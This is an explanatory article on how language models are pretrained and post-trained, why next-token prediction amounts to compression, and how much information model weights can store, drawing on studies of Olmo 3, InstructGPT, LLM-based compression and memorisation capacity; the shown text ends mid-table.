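# How language models compress text into their weights, and what post-training changes

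## What are pretraining and post-training?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train these models, including the familiar chat assistants, in two phases. In pretraining, they have the network predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it to reduce its prediction errors. In post-training, they train the resulting network further on a much smaller amount of chosen material until it answers questions, follows instructions or works through a maths problem step by step.

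### Tokens, weights and the loss

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token can be a common word, part of a rare word, or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. The list for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 50,257 entries, according to the UT Austin lecture slides *How models are made*.

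The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the network. The network turns each incoming token into a long row of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), multiplies those rows by its weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Before training, the weights are random and the probabilities are useless. Training repeatedly has the network predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, uses backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to make the actual token more probable. If the trained network completes "The capital of France is" correctly, it does so because training adjusted the weights to reduce the error on such sentences, without anyone entering grammar rules or a list of capital cities.

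The model's weights don't change after training ends. A prompt affects only the numbers the network computes during that call. One common misunderstanding, according to lecturers at UT Austin, is that a good prompt teaches the model something it will keep for the next session.

The error that training reduces has an exact definition. It is the log-loss, or cross-entropy: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a token with one quarter costs 2, and so on down. Suppose a model meets the sentence "The kettle is boiling." and gives its five tokens these (invented) probabilities:

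| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| kettle | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| boiling | 1/8 | 3 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The model's total loss on the sentence is 20 bits, so the log-loss is 20 divided by 5, or 4 bits per token. Half of the total comes from "kettle", since almost any noun can follow "The". More training on text about kitchens might raise the probability of "boiling" from 1/8 to 1/2, which would reduce the total to 18 bits and the log-loss to 3.6. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over GPT-3's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, or 78 for the sentence. People describe pretraining as compression because a coding program could use this model to shrink the sentence to about 20 bits.

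### The scale of pretraining

Few developers publish what they train on, so the largest models are not the best documented ones. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is unusually well documented. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released its training data, code and weights, including copies of the weights saved at every stage of training.

The larger of the two Olmo 3 sizes has 32 billion weights. Its model card, Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, lists 64 layers and 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text, or roughly 170 tokens per weight. The text comes from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. Ettinger and colleagues fed the network about 8 million tokens at a time and changed the weights once per batch, for a total of somewhat under 700,000 changes. The first and main stage took about 44 days, most of them on 1,024 GPUs, the processors that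 do the arithmetic.

They trained in a number format that takes two bytes per weight, so the finished network fills about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from a course by Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 developers, puts a trillion tokens at 3 to 5 terabytes, so the 5.5 trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 16 to 28 terabytes, or 250 to 430 times the size of the weights. This is not a compression ratio in the ordinary sense, because nobody can unpack the original web pages from the weights.

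This is a small model by 2026 standards. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly ninety times as many. *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026) describes it as the largest model whose weights anyone can download.

### What a base model does with a question

The base model is the network after pretraining and before any post-training. It continues the text it is given. In a sample on Ai2's model card, the Olmo 3 base model continued "Language modeling is" with text that began "a key component of any text-based application". That looks helpful enough because the input was the start of an ordinary sentence, but a continuation of a request may not.

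The best-known comparison of a pretrained model with a post-trained one comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3. OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT produced an explanation, which begins "People went to the moon". GPT-3's output makes sense as the continuation of a document, because the prompt could plausibly be a line from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user wants.

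Newer base models still do this. *How language models are trained* (University of New Mexico, 2026) reports an April 2026 test of the base and post-trained versions of Ministral-3-8B, a model that the French company Mistral AI had released four months earlier. Asked to list three causes of the First World War, the base model produced a page from a homework-help site, complete with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from November 2013. The printed output ends before naming any causes. The post-trained version's outputs have headings, bold type and numbered lists, none of which the prompts asked for. Some of the difference may come from the prompts themselves, because only the post-trained model's prompts included the markers that separate user from assistant.

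The base model may still contain the answer. In Lambert's lecture in RLHF Book, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It correctly gives George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there, it continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

A user can get better behaviour from a base model by writing the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation. OpenAI tried this with a prefix meant to make GPT-3 follow instructions, but the people who rated the outputs still preferred InstructGPT. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The ratings measured how useful the answers seemed on one set of prompts from customers, so they don't show that the small model knew more or could do more.

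### From base model to assistant

Developers now add a phase between the two called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller and better selection of text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a mix of 100 billion tokens with a large share of code, maths and question-answering. They also included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They count mid-training as part of making the base model, as does nearly everyone who uses that term for a recent release, so the term covers more than it did in 2022. A base model of this kind has already trained on many requests followed by answers, so it is probably less helpless than GPT-3's list of exercises suggests.

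Three methods then do most of the work of post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect example prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the network to predict them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The loss usually counts only the answer's tokens, so the network learns to write the assistant's part and not the user's.

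In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. At this stage, Olmo 3's training instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model.

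Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last and replaces the judge with a program. The model writes an answer, the program checks whether the number is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes the successful answers more probable. This suits maths and programming, where answers are easy to check. Olmo 3 extends reinforcement learning to general chat, where no program can determine whether an answer is right.

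For the 32-billion-weight model that reasons at length before answering, Olmo 3 Think, the whole sequence looked like this:

| Stage | What the model trained on | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, PDFs, code and other text | about 44 days |
| Mid-training | two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged afterwards | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | about 1 day |
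| SFT | prompts with answers that include long reasoning | about 2 days |
| DPO | pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days by cluster faults |
| RLVR | problems with checkable answers, and general chat | about 5 days |

Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained a one-billion-weight model from the previous Olmo generation through the same stages. SFT started from the endpoint of mid-training, DPO from the final SFT model, and RLVR from the final DPO model. Post-training therefore adjusts the same weights that were trained to predict web pages, and the assistant is not stored separately.

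*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order as Ai2's for another fully open model: pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The first half of post-training is older than these models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes using demonstrations first and then rankings of outputs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the ideas behind that method to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

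Developers can also skip stages. Ai2 made RL-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the Olmo 3 base model, without SFT or DPO, so that researchers could see how much the result depends on the pretraining data. Different teams can also build different assistants from the same base model. Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 used Meta's Llama base model, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training* recounts. Its developers claim in Interconnects' *Tülu 3* that it beat Meta's own post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes. They had chosen those versions as the target to beat, so the claim needs some caution, but it suggests that post-training can make a difference even when the base model is the same.

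Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model, and in what way. OpenAI argued in 2022 that post-training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, reasoning that a procedure using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining had little chance to teach anything new. Some post-training now uses a much larger share of compute. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That took about 4,700 GPU-days, or some 12% of the roughly 40,700 used for the main pretraining stage, though much of the time in such a run goes to writing out trial answers rather than changing weights.

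OpenAI's conclusion may be outdated, as its arithmetic is. We can't tell from a training schedule, because the answer depends on what the weights contain when pretraining stops and how post-training changes that.

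## Why is predicting text the same as compressing it?

The invented model's prediction error on "The kettle is boiling." was 20 bits, which is also almost exactly the size of the file if the model is used to compress that sentence. This follows from a theorem that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948, and a coding method from the 1970s that comes within about two bits of the theorem's limit on compression.

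### The shortest possible code

Take a source that emits only three symbols: A half of the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Two bits per symbol would be enough to tell them apart. It is cheaper to write A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11, because the average length is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Shannon's source coding theorem says that no lossless code can have a lower average than the source's entropy, which here is also 1.5 bits:

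H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The limit exists because short code words are scarce. If a reader is to split a stream of bits into symbols without separators, no code word can be the beginning of another. A code word of length ℓ therefore uses up a fraction 2^−ℓ of all possible bit strings. The word 0 uses up half of them, 10 and 11 use up a quarter each, and none remain. So choosing code lengths amounts to choosing a probability distribution q, with a length of −log₂ q(x) for each symbol. If the symbols really follow the distribution p, the average length is

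−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Someone who designed the code believing that B was the common symbol and A a rare one would use 1.75 bits per symbol on average, a quarter of a bit more than necessary.

The left side of that equation is the log-loss. For a language model, q is the model's distribution over the next token and p is the process that produces the text. Nobody knows p, but the average loss over real text estimates the left side directly. The entropy H(p) depends only on the text, so training can reduce the loss only by bringing q closer to p, and each bit removed from the loss shortens the code by one bit. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) concludes that current training methods "use a maximum-compression objective".

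### Arithmetic coding on three tokens

A token with probability 0.8 has an ideal code length of 0.32 bits, but a code word must be a whole number of bits long. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the text so far is "They flew", the next three tokens are "to", "New" and "York", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the token that came next, divides that slice in the same way using the model's new probabilities, and repeats.

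| Token | Probability | Slice the coder keeps | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 |
| York | 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.1 |

(The slice for "New" starts at 0.25 because, in this example, the tokens ahead of it in the order have half of the probability between them.)

The coder then outputs a short binary number that identifies the final slice. Each binary digit halves the interval, with 0 keeping the lower half and 1 the upper. The digits 0, 1, 0, 0 narrow the full interval to 0–0.5, then 0.25–0.5, then 0.25–0.375, then 0.25–0.3125. That last interval lies inside the slice from 0.25 to 0.35, so the four bits 0100 encode all three tokens. Three bits are not enough, because 0.25–0.375 also covers other continuations of "to New".

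The width of the final slice is the product of the probabilities, 0.1, so the ideal code length is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, which the coder had to round up to 4. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the ideal length is also the sum of the losses on the individual tokens, 1 + 2 + 0.3. If 50,000 tokens were equally likely at each step, the same three would take about 47 bits.

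To decode the number, the receiver runs the same model on "They flew" and gets the same probabilities. The number falls in the slice for "to", so the receiver adds that token to the text and runs the model again. This works only if the sender's and receiver's computers produce identical probabilities. The receiver also needs an end marker or a token count to stop in the right place.

Arithmetic coding rounds up to a whole number of bits once per text rather than once per token, which makes the compressed text noticeably smaller. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's LLaMA 7B to compress Wikipedia text. On the first batch of 100,000 tokens, the model's loss was 0.688 bits per character, and arithmetic coding used 0.689. A simpler code that rounded every token up to a whole number of bits used 0.822.

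The equality also holds in reverse, so any compressor can generate text. The method is to try each possible next character, measure how much it lengthens the compressed file, and give the highest probability to the characters that lengthen it least. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, the standard file compressor, on a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords. Gzip produced gibberish with a few fragments of English, while DeepMind's Chinchilla models continued the article in fluent sentences about life peers.

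### The shortest program

Entropy is a property of a random source, not of a single text. The corresponding measure for an individual string is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program computes them, even though gzip can exploit only the fact that they are all digits. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but the length of any program that prints a string is an upper bound on that string's complexity, including a program made up of a language model, a decoder and a compressed file.

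In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that also favors short programs. It averages the predictions of every programmable predictor, weighting each by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. The mixture's probability for a text, S(x), is at least the contribution of any one predictor q, so S(x) ≥ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x). In bits, this becomes −log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q). Solomonoff's predictor therefore never needs more bits than the best predictor plus the length of that predictor's program, however long the text is. No computer can run it, and pretraining is at most a distant approximation, since it searches one family of networks in small steps with no guarantee of finding a short description. A language model's log-loss also measures only the bits needed for the data, corresponding to −log₂ q(x), and leaves out the bits needed to describe the predictor, ℓ(q).

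### What happens when the weights count

Delétang and colleagues measured both terms. They connected Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 2 7B to an arithmetic coder and compressed three datasets of 1 GB each: the start of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia (known as enwik9), greyscale patches of photographs from ImageNet, and recorded speech from LibriSpeech. They split the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece without giving the model access to the others. So that the text models could process images and sound, they converted each byte into a text character. This lost one bit per byte, which they stored separately.

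The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The researchers trained the small transformer themselves on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
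| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The results on images and speech attracted the most attention. Chinchilla was trained on text, yet its 70-billion-weight version beat the image format PNG (58.5%) and the audio format FLAC (30.3%). The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures than the results table does, 43.4% and 16.4%, but Chinchilla beats both formats on either set of figures. The paper's explanation is that a large model picks up the statistics of the data from the earlier part of each piece.

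That result looks fragile. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, fed images and audio to open models using the tokens that their vocabularies reserve for raw bytes. Every model they tried made the files bigger, to between 146% and 212% of their original size. Llama 2 7B, which had reduced photographs to 53% in the earlier experiment, expanded the ones in this test to 182%. Gzip still shrank these photographs to 65%, so the encoding is a more likely cause of the expansion than the change of pictures. Text models seem to be good at finding patterns in sequences of familiar characters, which is a narrower ability than general-purpose compression.

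The last column of the table shows a bigger problem with using these models as compressors. Llama 2 7B has 7 billion weights at two bytes each, so the receiver needs 14 GB of weights to unpack even a 1 GB file. Compared with gzip, the model saves 32.3 − 8.9 = 23.4% of the text's original size, so it takes about 60 GB of similar text to offset the 14 GB of weights. Compared with LZMA2, it takes about 100 GB. Chinchilla 70B needs nearly 600 GB to offset its weights when compared with gzip. Compressing the weights hardly helps, since gzip reduced those of a small transformer only to 92% of their original size.

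A two-part code is a message that contains a model followed by the data coded with that model. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that makes the two parts together shortest. A model with too few weights predicts badly, and one with too many takes up more space than its better predictions save, so the best size grows with the amount of data. For 1 GB of data, the best size is small. The 3.2-million-weight transformer in the table beats LZMA2 even with its weights counted, although it was trained on a tenth of the test file. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) removes that advantage by testing small transformers on data from outside their training sets. With their weights counted, models with millions of weights still beat gzip and LZMA2, and the best one compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. The models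 did poorly on types of data absent from their training.

A prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same training program and the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of text with that network, which takes about as many bits as sending the text uncompressed, and then trains the network on the batch. The receiver decodes the batch, performs the same training step and arrives at identical weights. Both use the improved network for the second batch, and they repeat the process until all the text has been sent. The length of the message is the size of the training program, which is tiny, plus the network's loss on each batch before training on it. The drawback is that the receiver has to repeat the entire training run.

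This changes the conclusion because the receiver can compute the weights from the program and the text already decoded, so they don't have to be sent. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.85 bits per byte for transformer-based compression of Wikipedia, from work by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, compared with 2.58 for gzip. Those figures are 10.6% and 32.3% of the original size. Delétang and colleagues list Bellard's programs among those that train only on the stream they are compressing. So a network that starts untrained gets close to Llama 2's 8.9% without having to send 14 GB of weights.

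A pretraining run that sees each text once already does most of what a prequential code requires. Suppose Olmo 3's loss averaged 3 bits per token (a plausible round number, not a published one) over its 5.5 trillion tokens. The code would take up about 2 terabytes, compared with 16 to 28 terabytes for the original text. Even the two-part code compresses a corpus that large well, because the 64 GB of weights add only about 3% to the 2 terabytes.

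*Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes that researchers still disagree about whether to count the weights in the total compressed size. The weights clearly don't count when you send a file to someone who already has the model. But a claim that the model has found a short description of its training data must also account for the model itself. The prequential code does this more fairly than the two-part code, which counts 16 bits for every weight, whether or not the weight holds that much information.

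### A lossless code and a lossy record

People who call a language model "a compressed version of the internet" usually combine two claims. The first is that a model helps compress text without loss. This is true of any text, including text written after training ended, but the compressed file has to contain every bit that the model failed to predict. If that file is deleted, the text can't be recovered from the model alone. The second claim is that the weights themselves are a record of the training corpus. This is also true, but the record is lossy. Some passages survive word for word, and most do not. The prediction losses that determine the compression rate can't be used to identify which passages survive.

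Compression rates on old and new text give a rough idea of how much a model relies on stored passages and how much on knowledge that carries over. Li and colleagues used models released in 2023 to compress front-page BBC news articles from 2017 to 2023. The 65-billion-weight LLaMA shrank articles from 2017–2022 to about 7.2% of their original size and those from 2023 to 8.0%. Most of its training data came from 2020 or earlier, so the older group includes some articles that can't have been in that data, and the true gap is probably wider. There was no such gap for scientific papers. If the model relied mainly on stored articles, it should do far worse on news outside its training data. Most of the saving therefore appears to come from knowledge that carries over to new text, and a smaller part from the particular texts or events of the training period.

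### How predictable is English?

The source coding theorem implies that the loss can't be lower than the entropy of the text, and nobody knows the exact entropy of English. A predictor gives only an upper bound on the entropy, because its code length includes its errors. Shannon got his bounds in 1951 by having people guess the next letter. Thomas Cover and Roger King later had people bet on the next letter and arrived at about 1.3 bits per character.

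Language models have pushed the bound well below that. Valmeekam and colleagues measured 0.71 bits per character with LLaMA 7B on text from Wikipedia, but warned that the model had probably trained on it. They measured about 0.85 on a book that Project Gutenberg released in May 2023, after LLaMA's training. The second figure is safer, but it comes from a single book, and Gutenberg mostly releases old works that may have been online elsewhere. Larger models do better still. Badger and Neligeorge quote 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 on excerpts from the Pile, a public training corpus of mixed text. The same warning about training data applies.

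How well a model can compress text also depends on how much preceding text it uses. Shannon thought that predictability levelled off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested this with four models on web pages and found that the code length was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, the longest context tried. Some of the decline came from tokens that a long context makes almost certain. Poems had a longer code length per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and it did seem to level off as the context grew. In a model trained for the study, predictions from short contexts became nearly as good as they would get early in training, while the use of distant text improved much more slowly.

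If the decline never stopped, the entropy per character of an endless text would be zero, as Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured from Shannon's data. English would keep getting easier to predict the more of a text one had read, though it would never become trivial. Scheibner and colleagues regard their curves as consistent with the conjecture but can't confirm it, and they can't tell whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the slow decline, in which a reader keeps growing more certain about the text's "effective grammar", but it assumes that little else changes at long range. So far, researchers have found progressively lower upper bounds on the entropy but haven't agreed on its value.

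### Are better compressors more capable?

A model can only give a high probability to the last number in a worked sum if it can do the sum, or something equivalent. This is the intuition behind an old claim that compression and intelligence are closely related, though some researchers equate the two. If the claim holds for language models, those that compress text better should score higher on tests.

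In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this on 31 public models and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and maths. They measured how well each model compressed web pages, Python code and maths papers, chosen to be newer than the models' training data where possible. They used bits per character because models with different vocabularies split text into different tokens. The unit can change which model appears to compress better. In measurements by Li and colleagues, ChatGLM3 needs fewer bits per token than Qwen on the same Wikipedia text (2.70 against 2.75) but more bits per character (0.67 against 0.62).

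The relation was close to a straight line, with a correlation between bits per character and average score of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each subject (−1 would be a perfect line). A model's average score was typically about 3 percentage points off the line, not much more than rewording the prompts can change it. The models came from different companies and had different designs, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of successive versions of one model.

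The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared maths scores with the compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code, as one would expect if a skill accounts for only a few bits in the texts where it appears. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the maths fit, because those models scored higher than their compression predicted and had probably trained on the benchmark's questions. Excluding them is reasonable, but their scores also show that a developer can raise a score without a matching improvement in compression.

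Li and colleagues found much the same for seven models of about 7 billion weights. The models' ranking by how well they compressed new code almost matched their ranking on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with only two neighbours swapped. Their ranking by how well they compressed scientific papers matched their ranking on MMLU, a set of exam questions, less closely. InternLM came last on compression and fourth on the exam.

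Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) dispute the straight line for programming in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* They repeated the earlier comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. They then built a broader test with more programming languages and tasks, measured compression on GitHub projects from after the models' training, and briefly trained every model to answer in the right format. On this test, bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, so each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by a similar factor instead of adding a fixed number of points. They suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The exact formula deserves little weight, because they chose the logarithm after trying several fits and a score with a maximum of 100% can't keep multiplying. In both studies, though, models that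 compress code better tend to score higher.

Neither study shows that compression causes ability. A bigger model trained on more text improves at both, and a correlation across models can't separate the two. Some work now treats the link as settled all the same. *Information Capacity* (2025), for example, uses a model's compression gain as its measure of intelligence and divides it by the computing cost. (The "entropy law" of Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Law*, is a separate idea despite the similar vocabulary: it concerns how compressible the training data is, and says that less repetitive data produces better models.)

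A more serious objection is that a model can become far more usable while learning almost nothing new about code, as happened in the formatting step of the code study. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on one programming benchmark before this step, and only one after training on at most a few thousand examples. Xuyang and colleagues had picked examples of a kind the models had already seen in pretraining, so that the step would add as little knowledge as possible. Post-training does this on a larger scale. Raters preferred the small InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, even though the small model was almost certainly much worse at compressing web pages.

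Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only base models, arguing that a fine-tuned model no longer predicts arbitrary text. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They suggest that a base model's compression may predict how well its fine-tuned version will score, and cite early evidence from LLaMA models on maths. The claim that remains is that how well a base model compresses a kind of text is a good guide to its ability on related tasks, once it has been made to attempt them.

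Supervised fine-tuning still fits the description of training as compression, because it shortens the code for helpful answers, though it may lengthen the code for web pages. Reinforcement learning fits less well, because there is no fixed text to compress.

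## How much information can the weights hold?

A weight stored in 16 bits may hold much less than 16 bits of information. To find out how much a network stores, researchers compare the code length of its training data with and without the trained weights. If the weights shorten the code by a million bits, they must hold at least a million bits of information about the data.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

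Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, divide what a model has learned from its training data into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that produces the data, which also helps with new texts. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular texts in the training set. Their example is a training text containing a question about the value of 2 to the power of 100 and the 31-digit answer. If a model outputs those digits, the output alone doesn't show whether it memorised them or calculated them.

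To tell the two apart, they bring in a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data. The unintended memorisation of a text x is the number of bits that the trained model saves someone who already has the reference model:

M(x) = K(x | reference) − K(x | reference, trained)

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, except that the program may also use the models after the bar. Morris and colleagues estimate K from the code lengths that arithmetic coding would give. For the second term, they use whichever of the two models assigns the text the higher probability.

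Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one. The trained weights then hold 50 bits about that passage. If the passage took 230 bits with the trained model, the coder would use the reference model and the memorisation would be zero. The digits of 2 to the power of 100 would also count as almost no memorisation, provided the reference model can calculate them.

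The measure's weak point is the choice of reference. If the reference lacks some general knowledge that the trained model has, the measure counts that knowledge as memorisation.

### Filling a network with random strings

Random data removes this problem because there is nothing to generalise. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a list of 2,048. The correct reference gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so encoding a token takes 11 bits and encoding a string takes 704. Any shorter code must come from memorisation.

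They trained small GPT-2-style networks, with about 100,000 to 20 million weights, from scratch on sets containing different numbers of strings. Each run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. When the set was small, the network memorised all of it. As the set grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off. They take this plateau as the network's capacity.

The amount of information stored in one network with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight. That is 3.1 megabytes, the content of some 36,000 strings, in a network whose weights take up 13.7 megabytes.

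Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, with a fitted slope of 3.64 bits per weight. Individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per weight and averaged 3.51. When Morris and colleagues repeated the training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, the average rose only to 3.83. Doubling the precision therefore added 9% to the capacity, so most of the extra bits weren't storing training data.

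They also tested whether the figure could predict how much a network would memorise when they changed the length of the strings and the size of the vocabulary. They predicted that a network would memorise the whole set if it had the capacity, and otherwise as much as its capacity allowed. The predictions were off by less than 2% on average.

These measurements are lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to use the weights. On the largest sets, the networks hadn't reached the plateau when training ended. The largest network in this experiment was about 400 times smaller than an 8-billion-weight model. Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other designs, datasets or training methods.

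### Real text and double descent

For real text, they used 64-token pieces from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and removed all duplicates. Their reference model had trained on far more of the collection. Total memorisation again rose with the size of the training set until it approached the network's capacity. As the set kept growing, both total memorisation and the amount memorised about a typical piece fell. They interpret this as the network replacing details of individual texts with patterns that apply to many of them.

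As the training set approached the network's capacity, the loss on new text rose. Once the set held more bits than the network could store, the loss fell quickly, a pattern called double descent. Other researchers had seen double descent before, but Morris and colleagues measured both the training set and the network's capacity in bits, and found that the turning point came where the two were equal. They suggest that a network that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this sharing produces generalisation. The timing fits this explanation, but they offer it only as one theory and didn't test it directly.

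The network memorises some pieces of real text more than others. In a 20-million-weight model that had trained past its capacity, the pieces with the rarest words were usually the most memorised. Most of these were fragments of Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew in a mainly English collection. The model could reproduce one Japanese sentence from its first token.

Morris and colleagues also have some evidence from larger models, though it is indirect. They tried to guess whether a text had been in the training set from the model's loss on it, and scored the guesses on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A formula based on the ratio of capacity to data, which they had fitted to small networks, predicted the scores for a model with 1.5 billion weights:

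| Training tokens per weight | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| about 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| about 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

This supports the idea that the ratio matters at larger sizes, but it doesn't directly measure whether the figure of 3.6 bits per weight holds there. At Olmo 3's ratio of about 170, the formula predicts that this simple test would do no better than chance on an average text.

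### How many usable facts fit

A network that has memorised random strings can't do anything useful with them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a network can store in a form it can use to answer questions.

They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They drew these at random, except for the place of work, which followed from the employer. A program turned the facts into short biographies, choosing from 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. The networks, again mostly of the GPT-2 design, were trained on the same facts many times but almost never in the same words.

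Because the facts are random, their information content is known exactly. A birth date, for example, is one of 67,200 possibilities, so it contains about 16 bits. All of a person's facts together contain 47.6 bits. Specifying which 10 million of the 160 million possible names are used adds about 4 bits per person. The full set for 10 million people therefore contains roughly 516 million bits.

To count how many of these bits the network had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li added up its loss on the names and facts alone. If the network gives the right birth date a probability of 1/4, its loss on the date is 2 bits, so it has learned 14 of the 16. Predicting the stock phrases around the date doesn't add to the count.

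After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the best networks held 2 to 2.3 bits of knowledge per weight. This was true for both deep and shallow networks, from 1 million to 500 million weights. After only 100 exposures, the best networks held about 1 bit per weight.

To test whether the knowledge was usable, they fine-tuned each network on questions and answers about half of the people, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. They then tested the network with questions about the other half. Accuracy was nearly as high as when the network completed sentences from the original biographies, except in networks filled to their limit, where it was lower by a factor of about 1.2. The varied wording was essential, because in their earlier work, networks that saw only one fixed biography per person could recite it but answered almost no questions about it.

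Capacity depended much more on the rest of the training data. In one set of experiments, seven-eighths of the tokens described a separate population of 100 million people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The values in the table are approximate, and those for mixed data are calculated from the losses that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Training condition | Bits of useful knowledge per weight |
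|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
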